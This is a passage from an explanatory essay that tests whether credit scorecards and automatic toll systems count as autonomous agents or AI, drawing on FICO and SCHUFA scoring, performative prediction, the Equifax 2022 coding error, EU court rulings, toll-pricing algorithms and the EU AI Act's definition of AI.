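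Because the regression supplied the weights, this is a machine-learned model, but anyone can read it and check it with a pencil.

FICO keeps its formulas secret but publishes rough weights for five kinds of information: payment history (35%), amounts owed (30%), length of credit history (15%), new credit (10%) and the mix of credit types (10%). The weights describe importance across the general population, so a borrower can't add them up to get a score. Many lenders still use FICO 8, which dates from 2009, while others use later versions or VantageScore. In July 2025, the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, announced that it would accept VantageScore 4.0 as well as the older FICO versions it had required.

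Germany's main credit bureau, SCHUFA, now has a scorecard that the public can read. SCHUFA introduced it on 17 March 2026, according to *The new SCHUFA score*, a customer guide from the bank BBVA. SCHUFA's website describes a scale of 100 to 999 points built from twelve criteria. The law firm PwC Legal reports that these criteria replaced about 250 data points, and that a person with no missed debts or similar "payment disruptions" automatically gets 264 points.

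The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected complaints from people whose rating under the new formula had fallen from "very good" to "good", "acceptable" or lower, though their finances had not changed. The complaints can't show how common this was, since people whose rating rose had little reason to write in, but they do show how much depends on who owns the formula. Lenders decide when to adopt it. SCHUFA reported in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* that about 25% of its business customers had switched, and it expected about half to have done so by the end of 2026. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval first.

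### Testing the scorecard for agency

A scorecard is autonomous in the weak sense, because nobody approves each score. It is much more like the payroll program than a thermostat. It calculates a score when a lender asks for one and does nothing until the next request, so it fails Franklin and Graesser's condition of acting over time. You can predict its output exactly from a table of five rows, so supposing that it wants borrowers to repay would not improve the prediction. It also fails Kenton and colleagues' test, because unless someone changed it, it would keep awarding the same points even if those points began to have quite different effects.

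The feedback condition needs more care, because scores do change the files that lenders score next. BBVA lists the number of existing contracts and the frequency of credit inquiries among the inputs to a SCHUFA score. An approval adds a contract, and an application adds an inquiry. Suppose the car buyer, refused at 590, applies to a second lender whose cut-off is 585. She lost the 10 points for not having applied recently when she made her first application, so she now scores 580, and the second lender refuses her too, though it would have approved her if she had gone there first.

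The scorecard's output has therefore affected its later input, but the scorecard didn't award 590 points in order to do this, and the effect is a by-product, like the payroll program's running totals. A system that scores people only on request could greatly affect their lives through this loop and still not be an agent.

### Predictions that change the outcome

The loop can also change whether people repay. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that charges an applicant a high interest rate because it judges her to be risky. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, so she is more likely to default. They call a prediction "performative" if acting on it influences the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a survey of later research, says this happens whenever a model makes predictions about people. That seems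 too broad, since a score that no lender reads won't affect repayment, but it is plausible for a score used to set interest rates.

A company would normally respond by retraining the model on newer data. Perdomo and colleagues write θ for the numbers that define a model, and D(θ) for the data that result once people act on that model's predictions. Retraining then follows the rule

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that gives the smallest average error on data from D(θₜ).

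Each new model is the best fit to data that the previous model helped to shape. A model is "performatively stable" if retraining on the data that results from its use gives the same model.

They illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction, and the same arithmetic works for two equal groups of borrowers. Suppose 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would repay if nobody scored them. Suppose also that lenders offer better terms to people with higher predicted repayment rates, so each percentage point that a prediction is above or below 50% raises or lowers the actual repayment rate by a quarter of a point.

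| Round | Predicted repayment | Actual repayment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% and 30% | 75% and 25% |
| 2 | 75% and 25% | 76.3% and 23.8% |
| 3 | 76.3% and 23.8% | 76.6% and 23.4% |
| Stable point | 76.7% and 23.3% | 76.7% and 23.3% |

At the stable point the predictions are accurate, so an auditor who compared them with the outcomes would find no fault. But the scoring itself has widened the gap between the groups from 40 points to about 53.

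Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles down like this if the measure of error has a suitable mathematical shape and a small change in the model never changes the data too much. If any of their conditions fails, it may never settle. Their experiments combined a real data set with a mathematical model of how people respond, so they don't show how strong the effect is in actual lending. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) relaxes the requirement that the model's influence be small. He proved that if part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model, as when some borrowers have steadier incomes, a suitably adjusted form of retraining converges to the direction of that stable part, however strongly the model influences the rest. In the example above, the direction would be which group is more likely to repay, but not how large the gap becomes.

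Lenders also get incomplete feedback, which retraining can't easily fix. A refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so the lender doesn't learn about mistaken refusals the way it learns about mistaken approvals.

### Scorer, retraining process or lender?

Ordinary retraining adapts to the effects of earlier predictions, but it doesn't choose a model because of the effects that the model will have. A different procedure could, by looking for what Perdomo and colleagues call the "performative optimum", the model with the smallest error on the data that it will itself produce. For the two groups of borrowers, that model predicts repayment rates of 90% and 10%, and the actual rates are 80% and 20%. Each prediction is off by ten points, but the average squared error is lower than at the stable point (0.170 against 0.179) because extreme predictions push people towards outcomes that are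 easier to predict.

A program that searched for this optimum would select its predictions partly for their influence on borrowers. It would come close to meeting Franklin and Graesser's requirement that an agent act "so as to" affect what it later senses. A lending program that approves a few applicants below the cut-off to learn whether they repay also comes close. Designers would still have given either program its goal, but the program would act in pursuit of that goal, which a scorecard does not do.

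| Test | Fixed scorecard | Automatic retraining | Lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it keep acting over time? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does its output affect its later input? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it act in order to have that effect? | No | Not in its ordinary form | Yes |
| Would it change its policy if its actions had different effects? | No | Yes, once new data arrived | Yes |

The lender is the clearest agent of the three. It aims to make money, sets prices based on the later repayments it expects, and would change them if borrowers began to respond differently, but it consists largely of people. The retraining process is a borderline case, and how much of it is automated varies by company. In traditional scoring, it involves long delays and many meetings. Lenders still use a FICO formula from 2009, and German banks have to consult a supervisor before they adopt a new score. A lender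 that let software retrain the model, move the cut-off and run its own trials would have built something much closer to an autonomous agent, even if each score still came from a table.

### Wrong files and wrong code

Most of the documented harm has more ordinary causes. The FTC carried out the largest careful measurement of errors in American credit files, working with researchers from two universities and FICO. They recruited 1,001 people from a random list of 174,680. A study associate reviewed each person's three credit reports with them by telephone and prepared a dispute letter for any alleged error that could affect a FICO score. At least eight weeks later, the associates obtained new copies of the disputed reports, and FICO recalculated the scores.

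| Result | People | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged at least one error that could affect a score | 262 | 26% |
| Had a report changed after the dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Had a score change as a result | 129 | 13% |
| Moved into a better risk tier | 52 | 5% |

The 5% matters most for borrowers, because lenders may use these tiers to set terms. Most of the score changes were small, and nine of the 129 people lost points when their files were corrected. An earlier study funded by the credit-reporting industry found a lower error rate, but it counted reports rather than people, and each person has three reports.

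The FTC's figures have two weaknesses. First, few people accepted the invitation (2.2% in one low-scoring band and 6.7% in a high one), and those who already suspected a mistake may have been more willing to take part. The researchers adjusted their invitations to match the national spread of scores, but that wouldn't remove this bias. Second, they counted an error as confirmed when a bureau changed the report, but bureaus sometimes make the wrong change. The CFPB found that Equifax had in some cases deleted accounts whether or not the furnisher said the information was correct, and had often kept information that a customer's documents contradicted.

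The CFPB's more recent figures come from Equifax's operations rather than a sample of the public. Equifax handled about 765,000 disputes a month. People can dispute accurate information, so this isn't an error rate, but it suggests that the problem continued after the FTC's study.

Equifax's 2022 coding error was a different kind of failure, because it could produce wrong scores from correct files. On 17 March of that year, the company changed the code on its scoring server, and some calculations then used a fixed date instead of the current one. On the invented scorecard, a borrower whose last late payment was 25 months ago should get 60 points for two years without a late payment. If the server's date were stuck two months in the past, the late payment would appear to be 23 months old and she would lose the 60 points.

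Most of the actual drops in scores were smaller. Equifax concluded that over 600,000 people had scores at least 10 points too low, including about 139,000 whose scores were too low by 25 points or more. The CFPB estimated that thousands of people may have received worse credit terms. The fault lasted about three weeks, until 8 April. In January 2025 the CFPB ordered Equifax to change its practices and pay a $15 million penalty. The CFPB's summary, *Equifax Inc. and Equifax Information Services LLC*, attributes the wrong scores to "test code" that the company had put into live use. Equifax agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

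This was clearly a bug, and it supports the view that bots are ordinary programs. Equifax found the faulty code and replaced it. But finding and correcting a fault may take longer than it sounds. FICO's formula was applied correctly to incorrect attributes, so inspecting the formula could not have revealed the problem. Equifax also sold some of the wrong attributes to other companies, whose own scores may then have been wrong. A separate fault that March duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 files. Equifax corrected that code by 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November.

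### Who can correct the outcome?

Nicolas Economou, the head of a legal technology company, gave credit scores as an example of people surrendering their agency to machines. In American Banker's *‘The AI body snatchers have already taken over’*, he said that people have "no way to challenge them, no control over them". This is an overstatement under American law, because a person can dispute an item in her credit file, and the bureau must normally investigate within 30 days. But this right covers only the facts in the file, not FICO's weights or the bank's cut-off.

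Even when a person disputes a fact in their credit report, software may handle most of the process. According to the CFPB, Equifax typically turned a complaint into one or two numeric codes and sent them to the furnisher, which replied with a two-digit code. The process was "almost entirely automated", and in the vast majority of cases Equifax accepted the reply without review. If a person sent more than two disputes about the same item within 90 days, Equifax presumed that the later ones were frivolous unless they contained something new.

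Many people give up disputing items they still think are wrong. The FTC went back to 121 participants whose disputes had left at least one item unchanged. Of these, 37 now accepted that the bureau had been right. The other 84 still thought that something was wrong, but half of them planned to take it no further. Corrections did seem to last, as only 2 of 202 people had a deleted item back in their files a year later. But according to the CFPB, Equifax's software could readmit a deleted debt if a different company submitted it, as happens when one debt collector sells the debt to another.

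European law gives people a claim against the scoring company as well. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from the scoring company SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and explained its methods in broad terms, but kept the weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the actual decisions. SCHUFA's defence thus relied partly on the distinction between score and lending rule, which corrects the 2008 summary.

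The Court didn't accept it as a complete answer. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation in principle forbids decisions that significantly affect a person and rest solely on automated processing, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The German court had found that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the Court held, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise the applicant would have nobody to ask, because the scoring company could say that it hadn't decided anything and the lender generally wouldn't know how the company had calculated the score. Where an exception allows such a decision, the applicant must at least be able to give her point of view, contest the result and get a person to intervene.

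The phrase "Thus whether you got the loan" was therefore wrong about the programs but roughly right about their effect, at least for lenders that behave like the banks in this case. The ruling doesn't make the scorecard an agent, because it was based on how much a score affects people. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in this refusal, and whether an exception applied.

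A right to contest a credit score is little use to someone who can't find out how it was produced. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The firm that made the assessment told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and the information it disclosed suggested that her credit was good. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm actually applied. A complicated formula or a description of every step wouldn't be enough, because she couldn't be expected to follow either. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which weighs her interests against the firm's.

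For the car buyer, such an explanation would be that lower card balances would have raised her score from 590 to 630. This helps her only if she also learns that the bank's cut-off was 600, which the scoring company may not know.

German courts are still working out what SCHUFA has to disclose. On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court of Justice sent four cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reported. Rijo (2026), in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, presented this as a defeat for the company, which can no longer rely on a secrecy claim alone and must explain how it weighs each type of data. Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, read the same judgment as a victory for the data collectors, because the duty to explain applies only if the lender's decision depends decisively on the score. That could be hard for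 applicants to prove, since it is the lender that knows how heavily it relies on a score. The judges seem to have recognised this difficulty, because according to Rijo they named six appeal courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers. In her commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), Beata Hubrig warned against dismissing the rulings as out of date merely because SCHUFA is replacing its old formula.

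## Is an automatic toll system an autonomous agent?

Suarez also used toll collection as an example, and as with credit scores, several programs and companies share the work. But a scorecard does nothing until a lender asks for a score, while the sensors on a toll road run day and night. A toll system therefore meets Franklin and Graesser's condition of acting over time. To be an agent under their definition, it must also act in a way that affects what it senses later. A system that charges a flat toll doesn't do this, but one that changes the toll with the traffic can.

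### From the road to the bill

Maryland stopped taking cash tolls in March 2020, and the Maryland Office of Legislative Audits' *Data Analysis of Electronic Tolling and Customer Service Processes* (2023) describes the system that replaced them. Cameras photograph the front and rear plates of every vehicle. Most vehicles carry an E-ZPass transponder, a radio tag linked to a customer's account. When the equipment detects a transponder, the system charges that account. Otherwise, software reads the plate number from the photographs and gives the reading a confidence percentage. Staff check low-confidence readings. The vehicle's owner then gets a bill at a higher rate to cover the extra processing.

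| Step | What happens | Does a person decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Equipment reads the transponder and photographs the plates | No |
| Plate reading | Software reads the number and rates its confidence | Only if confidence is low |
| Preparing the toll | Software combines the readings into one trip | Only if something is missing or invalid |
| Finding the owner | The system matches the trip to an account or opens a new one | Not usually |
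| Billing | Software works out the toll and any discount | No |
| Dispute | Staff look into a complaint and may cancel the toll | Yes |
| Non-payment | Late fees, debt collection or a suspended registration | People set the rules and may choose the cases |

In fiscal 2022, Maryland recorded 152 million toll transactions and billed nearly 21 million of them from a plate image. By fiscal 2025, the share billed this way was 12%, according to the Maryland General Assembly. Nobody looks at most of these transactions, so the system is autonomous in the weak sense.

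Reporting drivers with unpaid tolls is less automatic than Suarez suggested. Yonkers Times' *DiNAPOLI* reported that in 2023 New York's comptroller advised the state's Thruway Authority to change how it chose which registrations to refer for suspension, so that it would target persistent violators. Officials can also fail to pursue a debt. By January 2026, drivers from other states owed Maryland $818.1 million in tolls and penalties, and the Maryland Office of Legislative Audits found that the state had not used the means available to it to collect the money.

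### A flat toll

Suppose a bridge charges every car $4. Some drivers will take another route to avoid paying, so the toll affects how many cars the sensors detect. But the billing program charges $4 whether the bridge is empty or jammed, and it isn't built to maintain any particular level of traffic. If the officials who set the toll want fewer cars, they have to look at the traffic and change the price themselves.

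A toll system that varies its price by time of day is a little closer to being an autonomous agent. The Colorado Department of Transportation uses fixed time-of-day prices on some of its express lanes and traffic-based prices on others. The fixed prices may well spread traffic out, but a program needs only a clock to apply them, and people still revise the timetable in response to traffic.

### A toll that responds to traffic

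Interstate 394, which runs into Minneapolis from the west, has an express lane that is free for buses and carpools. Since 2005, people driving alone have been able to pay to use it. The price rises as the lane fills, which is supposed to keep solo drivers out before the lane slows down.

Hourdos, Janson and colleagues (2015), in *MnPASS Modeling and Pricing Algorithm Enhancement*, describe the calculation. Magnetic loops in the road measure traffic in the express lane every 30 seconds, and the software converts the count to a density in cars per mile of lane:

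density = (C ÷ P × 3,600) ÷ (S × N)

Here C is the number of cars counted, P is the length of the count in seconds, S is the average speed in miles per hour and N is the number of lanes. If 10 cars pass in 30 seconds at 50 mph in one lane, the flow is 1,200 cars an hour and the density is 24. The software averages the density over six minutes and drops any fraction. It then sets the toll at each entrance by the highest density between that entrance and the driver's destination.

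The price can change every three minutes. In *HOT or Not*, Janson and Levinson give the two tables that set the price at the time of their study. When density is above 18 cars per mile, the first table changes the price by 25 cents for each car per mile gained or lost, up to $1.50 at a time. The second sets a lowest and highest price for each range of density, such as $1.50 and $2.50 for densities from 19 to 31, and $2.50 and $3.50 for densities from 32 to 42. Across all densities, the price runs from 25 cents to $8.

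The densities in this example are invented, but the prices follow from the two tables.

| Time | Density | Change | Price before limits | Limits | Posted price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | 20 | | | $1.50 to $2.50 | $1.75 |
| 7:03 | 23 | +3 | $2.50 | $1.50 to $2.50 | $2.50 |
| 7:06 | 27 | +4 | $3.50 | $1.50 to $2.50 | $2.50 |
| 7:09 | 33 | +6 | $4.00 | $2.50 to $3.50 | $3.50 |
| 7:12 | 30 | −3 | $2.75 | $1.50 to $2.50 | $2.50 |
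| 7:15 | 26 | −4 | $1.50 | $1.50 to $2.50 | $1.50 |

If the design works as intended, some solo drivers see the $3.50 price at 7:09 and stay in the ordinary lanes, which helps lower the density at 7:12. Drivers already in the express lane keep the price they saw on entering, as Star Tribune's *Can MnPASS prices change while a driver is using the lane?* (2021) explains.

This program is an autonomous agent by Franklin and Graesser's definition, for the same reason that a thermostat is. It runs continuously and changes the price to change the traffic density it will measure next. People supplied its agenda, as they did the thermostat's. RCTC, the public body in charge of the express lanes on Interstate 15 in Riverside County, California, published that agenda in its *15 Express Lanes Toll Schedule May 2020* (2020). The schedule gives the pricing algorithm a target speed of 60 to 65 mph and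 limits it to one toll change every three minutes, of at most $3 per segment.

### What if higher prices attract cars?

Under Kenton and colleagues' test, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In the Minnesota lane, the effects may really have differed from what was expected, with higher prices attracting drivers instead of deterring them.

Between October 2012 and January 2013, researchers changed the prices on Interstate 394 and another highway in three trials, without telling drivers. The third, a five-week trial, gave the most consistent results. The researchers lowered the traffic densities at which the Interstate 394 price went up, expecting this to raise the average price by about 15%. Between 7 and 9 in the morning, the price was 39% higher than in the same weeks a year earlier, and density was 8% higher. In a comparison period just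 before the trial, both had been slightly lower than a year earlier. After adjusting for that, Janson and Levinson put the increases at 41% for price and 14% for density. Dividing the density increase by the price increase gives an elasticity of 0.34, meaning that each 1% rise in price went with a 0.34% rise in density.

They think drivers took a high toll as a sign that the ordinary lanes were jammed. This is plausible, since the signs showed a price but no travel times, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The price goes up whenever the lane fills, so anything else that brought more traffic would have raised both figures, and one comparison period can't rule that out. The first trial was also flawed because, as Hourdos and colleagues explain, the researchers had mistakenly based it on a price plan from 2005, so it cut prices at low densities and raised them at high ones.

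A Minnesota official told CBS News that the $8 price never lasts long because it discourages people. That could be true even if Janson and Levinson are right, because a driver who takes a $3 toll as a sign of traffic might still refuse to pay $8.

Suppose the elasticity is correct, the density is 24, the price is $2.00 and one more car per mile joins the lane. The price rises 12.5%, to $2.25. That attracts about 4% more traffic, which brings the density to 26 and the price to $2.50. The higher price attracts another car per mile. The price stops at $2.50 only because that is the maximum in the second table for that density. If the morning rush then pushed the density above 31, the price could start climbing again.

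Neither table lets the program detect that the price increases were making the lane busier. On its own, the program therefore fails Kenton and colleagues' test, like the thermostat connected to a cooler. The program and the people who maintain it pass together, because those people can notice the problem and rewrite the tables. Hourdos and colleagues designed four other pricing rules and tried them in a traffic simulation.

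People can only do this if they know what the program does. Brian Kary, an engineer at Minnesota's transportation department, told ITS International that the pricing algorithm used to be "a bit of a black box". A vendor supplied the calculations, and the department understood the general approach but not all the details. The department later moved the calculations to its own software, which gave it more control. The program was a fairly simple set of tables, and the agency responsible for it had lacked some of the details because a vendor held the software, not because of anything the program had learned.

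### Misread plates and double charges

The pricing program is the part of a toll system that most resembles an agent, but most documented errors come from the billing part, which is not an agent.

Even an accurate plate reader makes many mistakes on a busy road. The system on two express lanes near San Francisco must be 99.5% accurate on image-based tolls, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *'I haven't driven in SF in 20 years!'* (2026). At that rate, Maryland's 20.7 million image-based tolls in fiscal 2022 would have included about 104,000 errors, or 284 a day. Staff would catch some of these, and some misread numbers wouldn't belong to any car. But if even a tenth led to wrong bills, over 10,000 people a year would be billed for somebody else's trip.

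The same person can also be billed wrongly many times. Jilian Parker of Los Angeles received seven violation notices in April and May 2026 for trips near San Francisco, where she said she had not driven for 20 years. The notices totaled $73.50 and showed a photograph of another car, whose plate had a Q where hers had an O. The agency that runs the lanes said its system had misread the plate consistently and with high confidence, so the charges went through. Confidence scores are used to send doubtful readings to a person, but they don't catch wrong readings that score high. A driver whose plate resembles a regular commuter's may therefore get far more than an average share of the errors.

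The same report puts disputes at more than 72,000 a year among nearly 24 million toll invoices, or about 0.3%. The actual error rate could be higher or lower, because drivers can dispute correct bills and pay wrong ones without noticing.

Bad weather, dirt and awkward camera angles also cause misreadings, as Jalopnik's *What To Do When A Toll Camera Sends You A Wrongful Charge* (2026) explains. New plate designs can cause them too. Pennsylvania introduced a plate for the country's 250th anniversary with a slash through the zero, which was supposed to help officials tell it from the letter O, but plate readers confused it with an 8. *Drivers receiving wrong toll bills due to new Pennsylvania plate design* (Kent, 2026) reported in February that a handful of drivers had received wrong bills. A spokeswoman for the state's turnpike told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that this "isn't an easy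 fix", because the technology needed time and repeated exposure to the new characters, and she couldn't say when it would be ready. In October, drivers were still getting bills for trips they hadn't made, according to Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Zero problem* (2026).

Other errors don't involve reading plates. Maryland's auditors examined ten months of records from 2021 and 2022, covering more than 115 million toll transactions, and found 82,847 customers who might have paid more than once for a single trip. They checked 65 of these customers and found improper charges for 62. In 36 cases the system had charged the customer at least twice for one trip, in one of those cases because cameras in two lanes had recorded the same car. In the other 26 it had charged the customer for a different vehicle's toll. The auditors chose the 65 by judgment rather than at random, so the other 82,782 may have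 a different error rate.

Maryland's toll authority had reviewed a week of transactions from September 2022 and concluded that double charges and tolls sent to the wrong customer were rare. It attributed many complaints to customers' own mistakes, such as mounting a transponder badly. Errors can be rare and still affect many customers. If each of the 82,847 customers had received one wrong charge, that would be only 0.07% of the transactions.

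The same errors can look trivial or alarming depending on the total they are measured against. A 2025 audit of the New York State Thruway covered three weeks of tolls. According to Yonkers Times' *DiNAPOLI AUDIT*, the authority wrongly charged 36,000 tolls at one exit near Schenectady and missed another 8,000, for an error rate of about 5%. *Audit finds flaws in NY Thruway toll billing, discounts, and customer service* (2025) applied the 5% to all 22 million transactions the auditors examined, which would mean 1.1 million errors. The 44,000 errors at that exit are 0.2% of the 22 million. The auditors also found 92,000 tolls the authority couldn't charge because the plates were unreadable, so not all of the system's errors benefit its owner.

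### Who can stop a wrong charge?

Staff can cancel a toll that a driver disputes, but cancelling one bill doesn't necessarily prevent the next. FasTrak, the billing service, mailed Parker's first two notices on 7 April. Staff told her three times that they had dealt with the problem, but five more notices arrived, and one employee suggested that she change her licence plate. FasTrak eventually acknowledged the error and helped her. The problem was probably harder to fix because FasTrak sent the notices but a contractor for a different agency read the plates.

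Late bills are also hard to contest. Before Maryland switched to a new system in April 2021, tolls took an average of 279 days to appear on customers' accounts, so a driver might have to remember where her car had been nine months earlier. After the switch, the average was 20 days.

Some toll disputes depend on whether the customer or the toll authority has to prove who made the mistake. Maryland sells a $20 annual plan for unlimited trips over the Hatem Bridge, but customers must mount the transponder properly. In three weeks around the start of 2021, the system charged 4,465 of these customers a total of 7,813 tolls. The auditors examined photographs for 37 of the tolls and concluded that the authority should have cancelled 25. In 11 of those 25 cases, the photograph didn't show whether the transponder was in the right place. The auditors thought the authority should have had to prove the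 customer's mistake before charging for it.

Agencies have much more power over these systems than drivers do, as the failure of Florida's SunPass system showed. On 11 June 2018 a contractor, Conduent, launched new software for SunPass accounts and billing. The website and customer service didn't work properly, and customers made more than 232,550 calls on the first day, according to ClickOrlando's *Florida inspector general report details fallout from SunPass system upgrade* (2019). Orlando Weekly reported that an interruption planned for about a week lasted a month and left a backlog of 170 million transactions. The roadside equipment had evidently kept recording trips that the new software couldn't bill.

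It is hard to describe the toll system as beyond human control when officials could intervene and the governor could stop its penalties by order. The Florida Department of Transportation announced in August that Conduent had cleared the backlog, and charged the company nearly $800,000 in damages. The state also promised to bill Conduent for reimbursing motorists, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The following spring, the governor extended a suspension of late fees and penalties until June because of delayed and incorrect bills, according to AASHTO Journal's *Florida Governor Suspends SunPass, Toll-By-Plate Fees and Penalties Until June*.

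Fixing the billing was much harder than suspending the penalties. WTSP reported that the state had no backup because it had chosen not to run its old billing system alongside the new one. The governor's inspector general also found that the department had relied heavily on consultants to oversee the project, according to CBS News. At the end of July 2019, customers still owed about $184 million in tolls from the system's first year, WPTV reported.

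## What separates such programs from narrow AI and from general AI?

Programs differ on three separate scales: how they got their rules, how many kinds of task they can do, and how much they do without approval. Minnesota's pricing program runs all day without anyone's approval, but it consists of two tables that a clerk could apply by hand. Maryland's plate readers do something much harder to program, but produce only a plate number and a confidence percentage. People arguing about bots often combine the three scales into one, running from simple software through "narrow AI" to machines as capable as people.

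### Three scales

People either write a program's rules or use a training procedure to fit them to data. In his Brookings essay, Kroll gives this difference less weight than many writers do. He argues that a learned rule is still a rule because it fixes an output for each input, even if it is too complicated for anyone to have written. Its errors may be rarer, but they are less intuitive and harder to challenge.

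Simple rules can do a lot of harm too. In early 2021 Stanford's hospitals used a points formula to decide which staff would get the first COVID-19 vaccines. It gave far more weight to the risk of dying once infected than to the risk of infection, so it ranked senior staff and administrators above young doctors and nurses on the wards. Only five of the 1,300 residents (doctors in training) were in the first group. A review added two more but left in hundreds of senior staff who were working from home.

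Most bots do one kind of task, regardless of where their rules came from. An AI agent, in the sense common in 2026, can do many kinds. It is a language model (a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text) with tools such as a web browser, and it runs in a loop until its output marks the task as done.

| System | How it got its rules | Kinds of task | What it does without approval |
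|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll program | People wrote them | One | The whole monthly run |
| Toll plate reader | Mostly learned from pictures of plates | One | Reads most plates, but staff check doubtful ones |
| Credit scorecard | People chose the statements, and a regression supplied the weights | One | Calculates every score |
| Chess engine | People wrote the search, and the judgment of positions is now usually learned | One | Chooses a move, which its user may ignore |
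| AI agent of 2026 | Mostly learned, though people write the loop and the tools | Many | Anything from a single step to days of work, depending on its permissions |

Chess engines show that a program can change on one scale without changing on the others. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated positions by features that people had mostly chosen and programmed. Stockfish, a free engine that no human can beat, now evaluates them with a neural network, a model made of many simple connected calculations. Its makers replaced written rules with learned ones, but it still only plays chess.

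Autonomy and intelligence can also occur separately. A payroll program that starts itself each month is autonomous in the weak sense, but nobody would call it intelligent. Stockfish plays chess better than any grandmaster, but on a commentator's laptop it only suggests moves, and a person decides whether to make them. If someone connects the same engine to an online chess account, it gains permission to make moves itself but no extra skill. It can then play a thousand games overnight.

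### Narrow, weak and strong

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the term "narrow AI" in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He used it for systems that match or surpass people at a specific useful function that once required human intelligence. He contrasted it with "strong AI", machine intelligence with the full range of human abilities, which most researchers now call artificial general intelligence (AGI).

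The philosopher John Searle had already given "strong AI" a different meaning in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He described weak AI as the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, and strong AI as the view that a suitably programmed computer actually has a mind. This distinction doesn't depend on how many tasks a program can do, so a machine that could do everything a person can would still not prove strong AI in Searle's sense if it only simulated understanding.

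Writers soon mixed the two vocabularies. Stray's post *Weak AI Will Win* is about narrow AI and does not dispute Searle's views. The summary of Suarez's talk uses Kurzweil's sense of the term when it contrasts bots with "strong AIs" such as HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

Kurzweil also anticipated part of Suarez's argument. He wrote in 2005 that if every AI system in the world stopped working, the economy would stop too, because banks, transport and communications all relied on them. Kurzweil presented this dependence as progress. Three years later, Suarez drew a gloomy conclusion from much the same picture. Kurzweil's claim is hard to test because it depends on how much software counts as AI. A bank that lost all its software in 2005 would have had to close, but much of that software was closer to the payroll program than to Deep Blue. The claim is therefore better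 evidence of society's dependence on automation than of its dependence on machine intelligence.

AI researchers, including John McCarthy, who named the field, have long complained that people stop calling a method AI once it works. The computer scientist Larry Tesler turned this complaint into a definition of intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. For example, reading printed characters was once an AI research problem, but drivers now think of a license plate reader as a camera. The complaint has some force, because a field that has to give up its successes looks like a permanent failure. But people may also have a good reason to change their minds. Chess seemed to require general intelligence until a machine won by searching an enormous number of positions, and it was reasonable to conclude that chess required less than everyone had thought.

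The meaning of "narrow AI" is unstable because the term covers tasks usually thought to need intelligence, and opinions about those tasks change. Suarez's phrase "at best narrow AI" was therefore safe. "Narrow AI" fits the plate reader well enough and arguably fits the scorecard, but it doesn't fit the program that charges every car $4.

### What the law counts as AI

In the European Union, the question has legal consequences. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places duties on companies that supply or use certain AI systems, and does not cover other software. Its definition of an AI system closely follows one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Both define an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions.

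The Act also requires some autonomy, but not much. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (published in February 2025 and finalized that July) accept a system that needs a person to enter its inputs, as long as it then produces an output by itself. The payroll program would meet this requirement. A system also doesn't have to keep learning once it is in use. Whether a program counts as AI under the Act therefore depends almost entirely on the word "infers".

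The Commission, the EU's executive body, applies the word "infer" to how a system is built as well as how it is used. A system infers if its makers used a technique that derives a model from data or draws conclusions from knowledge that experts have encoded. Software that only carries out rules "defined solely by natural persons" does not infer. The Commission also excludes basic data processing, such as finding every customer who bought a certain product last month, and simple prediction, such as using last week's average temperature to forecast tomorrow's.

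This definition clearly excludes a hand-written toll rule like the flat $4 charge. It should also exclude Minnesota's price tables, because people wrote every number in them. It includes a plate reader that learned from labelled pictures. A toll system can therefore contain AI that is not an agent, and an agent (by Franklin and Graesser's definition) that is not AI.

The Commission's guidelines treat chess programs less consistently. They exclude a program that looks ahead through possible moves and judges positions by fixed rules, as Deep Blue broadly did, but they also list "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make something AI. This inconsistency supports the complaint in the legal blog Data Protection Report (2025) that the Commission's examples lacked "an obvious underlying logic".

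### The argument over scorecards

A logistic-regression scorecard is the hardest case, and the one with the most money behind it. Its makers derive a model from data, which is what the Commission means by inference. But the Commission places "linear or logistic regression methods" outside the definition, in a paragraph about mathematical optimisation. It grants that such models can infer, but says that they don't go beyond basic data processing. It counts it as one indication of this that people have used a method "in consolidated manner for many years", so its official guidance comes close to doing what McCarthy complained about.

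The wording followed a long dispute. In *Inside the financial sector's uphill battle to escape the EU's AI Act*, Bertuzzi (2024) reported that banks wanted regression excluded, while the Commission had told national representatives that it considered such techniques AI. Two months later, in *Financial sector sees last-minute disagreements over EU's definition of AI system*, Bertuzzi reported that an argument between Commission departments over regression had delayed the guidelines.

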